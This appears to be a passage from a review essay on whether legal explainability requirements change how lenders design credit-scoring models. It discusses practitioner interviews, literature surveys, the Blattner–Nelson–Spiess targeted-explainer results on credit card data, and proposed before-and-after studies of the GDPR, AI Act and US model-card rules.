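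*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a University of Stuttgart study, asked more directly about motives in interviews with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Four named the law as a reason they needed explainability. Three of those four had no standard practice for providing it, though two of the three used Shapley values. Here too, the law seems to have led people to add an explanation tool to the model they already had.

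Seven of the 14 interviewees said that explainability reduces accuracy. "We have to scale down to make it explainable," one told Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues. The study did not measure the loss, and the benchmarks described earlier found very little loss on tabular data. The interviewees could still be right about their own systems, because several worked on audio, face recognition or self-driving cars, where simple models do much worse. But a credit team that assumes an interpretable model will be far less accurate may never build one to compare.

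These three studies cover 55 people and depend on what those people remember and are willing to say. Someone may credit a law with a choice the team would have made anyway. Evite and colleagues add that self-reports can miss abandoned projects. This gap is serious because a requirement has its largest possible effect when a bank abandons a system it can't explain, which leaves no system to study.

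### What the research field has concentrated on

Surveys of the literature help to explain why so much of the evidence is about needs and opinions. Mancine, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Estado da Arte sobre Engenharia de Requisitos e Explicabilidade*, mapped research on explainability requirements for machine learning and found 27 relevant studies. They sorted these by the stage of requirements work that each one covered. Adding up their groups, with many studies counted at more than one stage, gives these totals:

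| Stage | What happens | Studies, of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Finding out what people need | 24 |
| Analysis | Resolving conflicts and choosing what to meet | 17 |
| Specification | Writing it down precisely | 7 |
| Validation | Checking that the requirements are the right ones | 8 |
| Management | Tracking requirements as they and the product change | 0 |

Only ten of the 27 papers evaluated anything with practitioners or in industry. Twelve were proposals or vision papers, and the other five used methods such as academic case studies and simulations.

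Analysis has been studied often, although researchers sometimes describe it as neglected too. Mancine and colleagues call it underexplored in the introduction to their 2026 paper but list it among the most studied stages in their results. A wider survey of requirements for all kinds of AI systems, *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024) by Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, found 126 studies, of which 104 dealt with analysis, 87 with elicitation, 77 with specification and 53 with validation.

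The missing research on requirements management matters most for understanding the effect on design, because someone has to follow a requirement from the contract through each version of the product to learn whether engineers met it, weakened it or dropped it. The Daimler Truck study described earlier went as far as validation, but its participants worked on paper and did not build anything.

Research on explanation methods has a similar bias. *Machine Learning post-hoc interpretability*, another mapping study, finds that most of this work serves data scientists debugging their models. A better debugging tool may improve a product, but that is little evidence of what a law does for the people the product affects.

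### A regulator who can't read the whole model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, use economic theory and real credit records to work out what a regulator should require. In their model, the lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. She can't take in the lender's whole model and sees only a short summary of it, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen inputs. The summary gives one weight for each of those inputs. She has two options:

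- **Require a simple model.** The lender may use only a few inputs. The regulator understands and controls everything, but the predictions get worse.
- **Restrict the summary.** The lender may use any model whose summary has the weights she sets. It then does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

Under the second option, the lender's best response is:

score = regulator's weights applied to the summarised inputs + whatever the summary misses in the lender's preferred model

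The regulator does better with the complex model if

disagreement that the summary misses < part of her own ideal model that a simple model misses

with both sides measured as average squared differences. If she and the lender disagree about little, or about something the summary captures, she should allow the complex model.

This example, adapted from one in the paper with invented figures, shows why the choice of summary matters. A lender's model adds 4 points to the estimated chance of repaying for borrowers who have a credit line secured on their home. The regulator would deduct 2 points because it is worried about a recession, in which such borrowers may do worse. The lender's model and the regulator agree about everything else, including past defaults.

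A simple model based only on past defaults ignores the credit line, so its score for these borrowers is 2 points away from what the regulator wants. If she allows a complex model but asks only about past defaults, the lender still adds its 4 points for the credit line and the score is 6 points away, so she would do better to insist on the simple model. If she asks about the credit line instead, she can set its weight at −2, which removes the disagreement and still lets the lender use everything else it knows.

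Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. Most explanation tools are designed to capture as much of a model's overall behaviour as possible, so they may describe inputs on which the two sides already agree.

### What the credit data showed

They tested this on the records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, and the simple ones were linear regressions with five. Every summary also used five inputs. The lender approved anyone with an estimated chance of repayment of at least 85 percent. The results for people not used in training were:

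| Model | Approval gap between majority and minority, in percentage points | Prediction error (mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, as the lender prefers | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, as the regulator prefers | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

When the complex model was restricted using a targeted summary, the gap almost disappeared, and the error was 10 percent higher than the unrestricted model's. The regulator's preferred simple model left a gap of one percentage point, and its error was 22 percent higher. The restricted complex model was therefore better for both sides.

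This result depends heavily on what counts as simple. A regression with five inputs is close to a model that fits on a card. The paper doesn't test an additive model with curves for hundreds of inputs, a type that performed nearly as well as boosted trees in the benchmarks described earlier. If that were the simple option, much of the advantage might disappear. The study is therefore good evidence against requiring very small models, but weak evidence against requiring interpretable ones.

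The regulator also has unusual knowledge and power. She knows how the data are distributed and what she and the lender disagree about, and she can dictate five weights. If she doesn't suspect the credit line, she won't ask about it. In one respect, though, she is weaker than some real inspectors, who can run a model on their own test cases instead of relying on a summary.

A second test concerned lending in a recession and used partly assumed data. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one, because nobody had observed them in a recession. Under that assumption, restricted complex models again beat simple ones.

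A refused applicant gains little from any of this, because she can't learn why the bank turned her down from five weights in a regulator's file. The researchers also trained every model themselves, so their results show what lenders could build under each rule. A real lender might instead leave the market or look for a loophole.

### Why so little is known

Differences in how people define the terms are part of the problem. The 14 people in the Stuttgart study gave definitions of explainability that fell into four groups, from building trust to avoiding bias. At CSIRO, some people took transparency to mean publishing code so that other scientists could repeat the work. These differences make it hard to combine studies, but a single study can choose one definition and count the designs that meet it.

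Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. One CSIRO participant told Sanderson and colleagues that publishing code costs money and usually lowers its commercial value, and another said that clients may insist on approving research papers before publication. Outsiders therefore seldom see the models a company considered and rejected. But secrecy doesn't make the research impossible, because a supervisor that already inspects banks' models could sort them by type and publish only the totals.

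The effect of explanation requirements is harder to separate from that of the other rules introduced with them. The GDPR's right to information about automated decisions took effect on the same day as many other privacy rules. Interviews have the same problem. Evite and colleagues asked people to rank compliance and ease of understanding separately, but one interviewee said that explainability was mostly for the regulator. When someone with that view ranks compliance first, the ranking partly reflects the importance of explainability. Better questions can't fully solve this. Researchers need an explanation rule that changes while other rules stay the same, or one that applies to some systems but not to similar ones.

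The choice of measure can also hide or reverse an effect. Suppose a lender replaces XGBoost with an explainable boosting machine so that its staff can read the curves. The new model would probably be larger by the component count described earlier, so a study using that count would record a loss of interpretability. Recording the type of model avoids this mistake, but would still class even a scorecard with 300 inputs as interpretable.

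Evidence about the AI Act's high-risk duties is lacking because those duties have been delayed, but the delay does not explain the lack of evidence about older duties such as the GDPR's. The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit is older than machine learning in lending, so researchers cannot compare lenders' use of machine learning before and after the rule.

### Comparing designs before and after a rule

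None of the interview studies, surveys or simulations above compares designs before and after a rule took effect. The closest evidence in them is a comparison between countries. Evite and colleagues cite a finding that technology companies lend more where banking regulation is less strict, and take it as a sign that lighter rules speed up the spread of new and often opaque credit models. But lending volume doesn't show which models the lenders use, and strict banking rules cover much more than explanations.

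A better study would follow two groups of lenders, only one of which has to obey the new rule. With invented figures:

| Share of credit models that are interpretable | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders under the rule | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Other lenders | 38% | 48% | +10 points |

The rule increased the use of interpretable models by an estimated 5 points. Their use rose 15 points among regulated lenders, but it also rose 10 points where the rule didn't apply, perhaps because the software improved. The estimate is the difference between these two changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

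The estimate is correct only if the share among regulated lenders would also have risen by 10 points without the rule. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the shares in the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they did not, the estimate is much less credible.

Even if they did, three things could distort the 5-point estimate. If a supplier redesigns its software for regulated lenders and sells it to everyone, the other lenders change too, and the study underestimates the effect. If regulated lenders switch early because they know the rule is coming, the 40 percent already includes part of the effect. And if lenders with black-box models stop lending, the share of interpretable models rises even though nobody has redesigned anything.

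The study would also have to be large. With a new sample of 200 lenders per group at each date, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so an effect of 5 points could not be distinguished from no effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect, researchers would need about 3,000 lenders per group at each date. If they followed the same lenders throughout, and only a fifth to a quarter changed their type of model, about 1,300 per group would be enough. Few countries have that many lenders. Counting models instead of lenders would give a larger sample, but models from the same bank tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models.

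Researchers should record more than the type of model, because a rule may lead a lender to drop inputs, keep better logs or rewrite its letters without changing the type of model. The most useful records would list the models each team tested and rejected, with their accuracy, to show any accuracy the team gave up. The bank's comparison of a scorecard, an EBM and LightGBM would be such a record if the bank kept the results.

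An experiment could answer a narrower question sooner, namely how the wording of a requirement affects the design. Researchers could give 40 development teams the same loan data and two weeks to work. They could tell half the teams that the system "shall be transparent", give the other half the testable requirements written earlier for the applicant, the loan officer and the complaints handler, and then compare the models, inputs and letters. However, the teams wouldn't face a real supervisor or real losses.

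### Two tests ahead

The US requirement to supply model cards for predictive tools in certified health record software ends on 28 December 2026. Companies selling similar tools outside certified software never had this requirement, so they can serve as a comparison group. Researchers could check now, and again in a year or two, whether developers in both groups publish model cards, test their tools on separate groups of patients and monitor for declining accuracy.

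The likely result is hard to interpret. Developers that have already built their cards can easily keep them after the rule is removed, so a small change would not prove that the duty had little effect when it began. Developers have also known about the proposal since December 2025, and some may already have stopped updating their cards. The comparison would mainly cover documentation and testing, since the duty never restricted the choice of model.

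The AI Act will allow a better test of how requirements affect model choice when its duties for credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027. Those duties don't cover fraud detection, so researchers could compare credit and fraud models within the same banks, where both have the same managers and suppliers and are subject to most of the same other rules. The comparison isn't perfect, because fraud models have to return results within milliseconds and a bank may use the same tools for both. Also comparing EU lenders with lenders elsewhere would show whether the two kinds of model were already becoming less alike.

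If applicants already have a right to an explanation, as the Act's text suggests, baseline figures collected in 2027 will include any effect of that right, and the later change would show only what the provider's design duties add. Because the grace period gives companies a reason to leave old models unchanged, researchers should also count new models separately and record how often lenders redesign old ones. If redesigns cluster in the autumn of 2027 and then nearly stop, the law will have discouraged lenders from redesigning old models.

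Someone has to collect the first set of figures before the duties begin, because banks overwrite old models when they retrain. A survey in 2029 would have to rely on what the banks' engineers remember.
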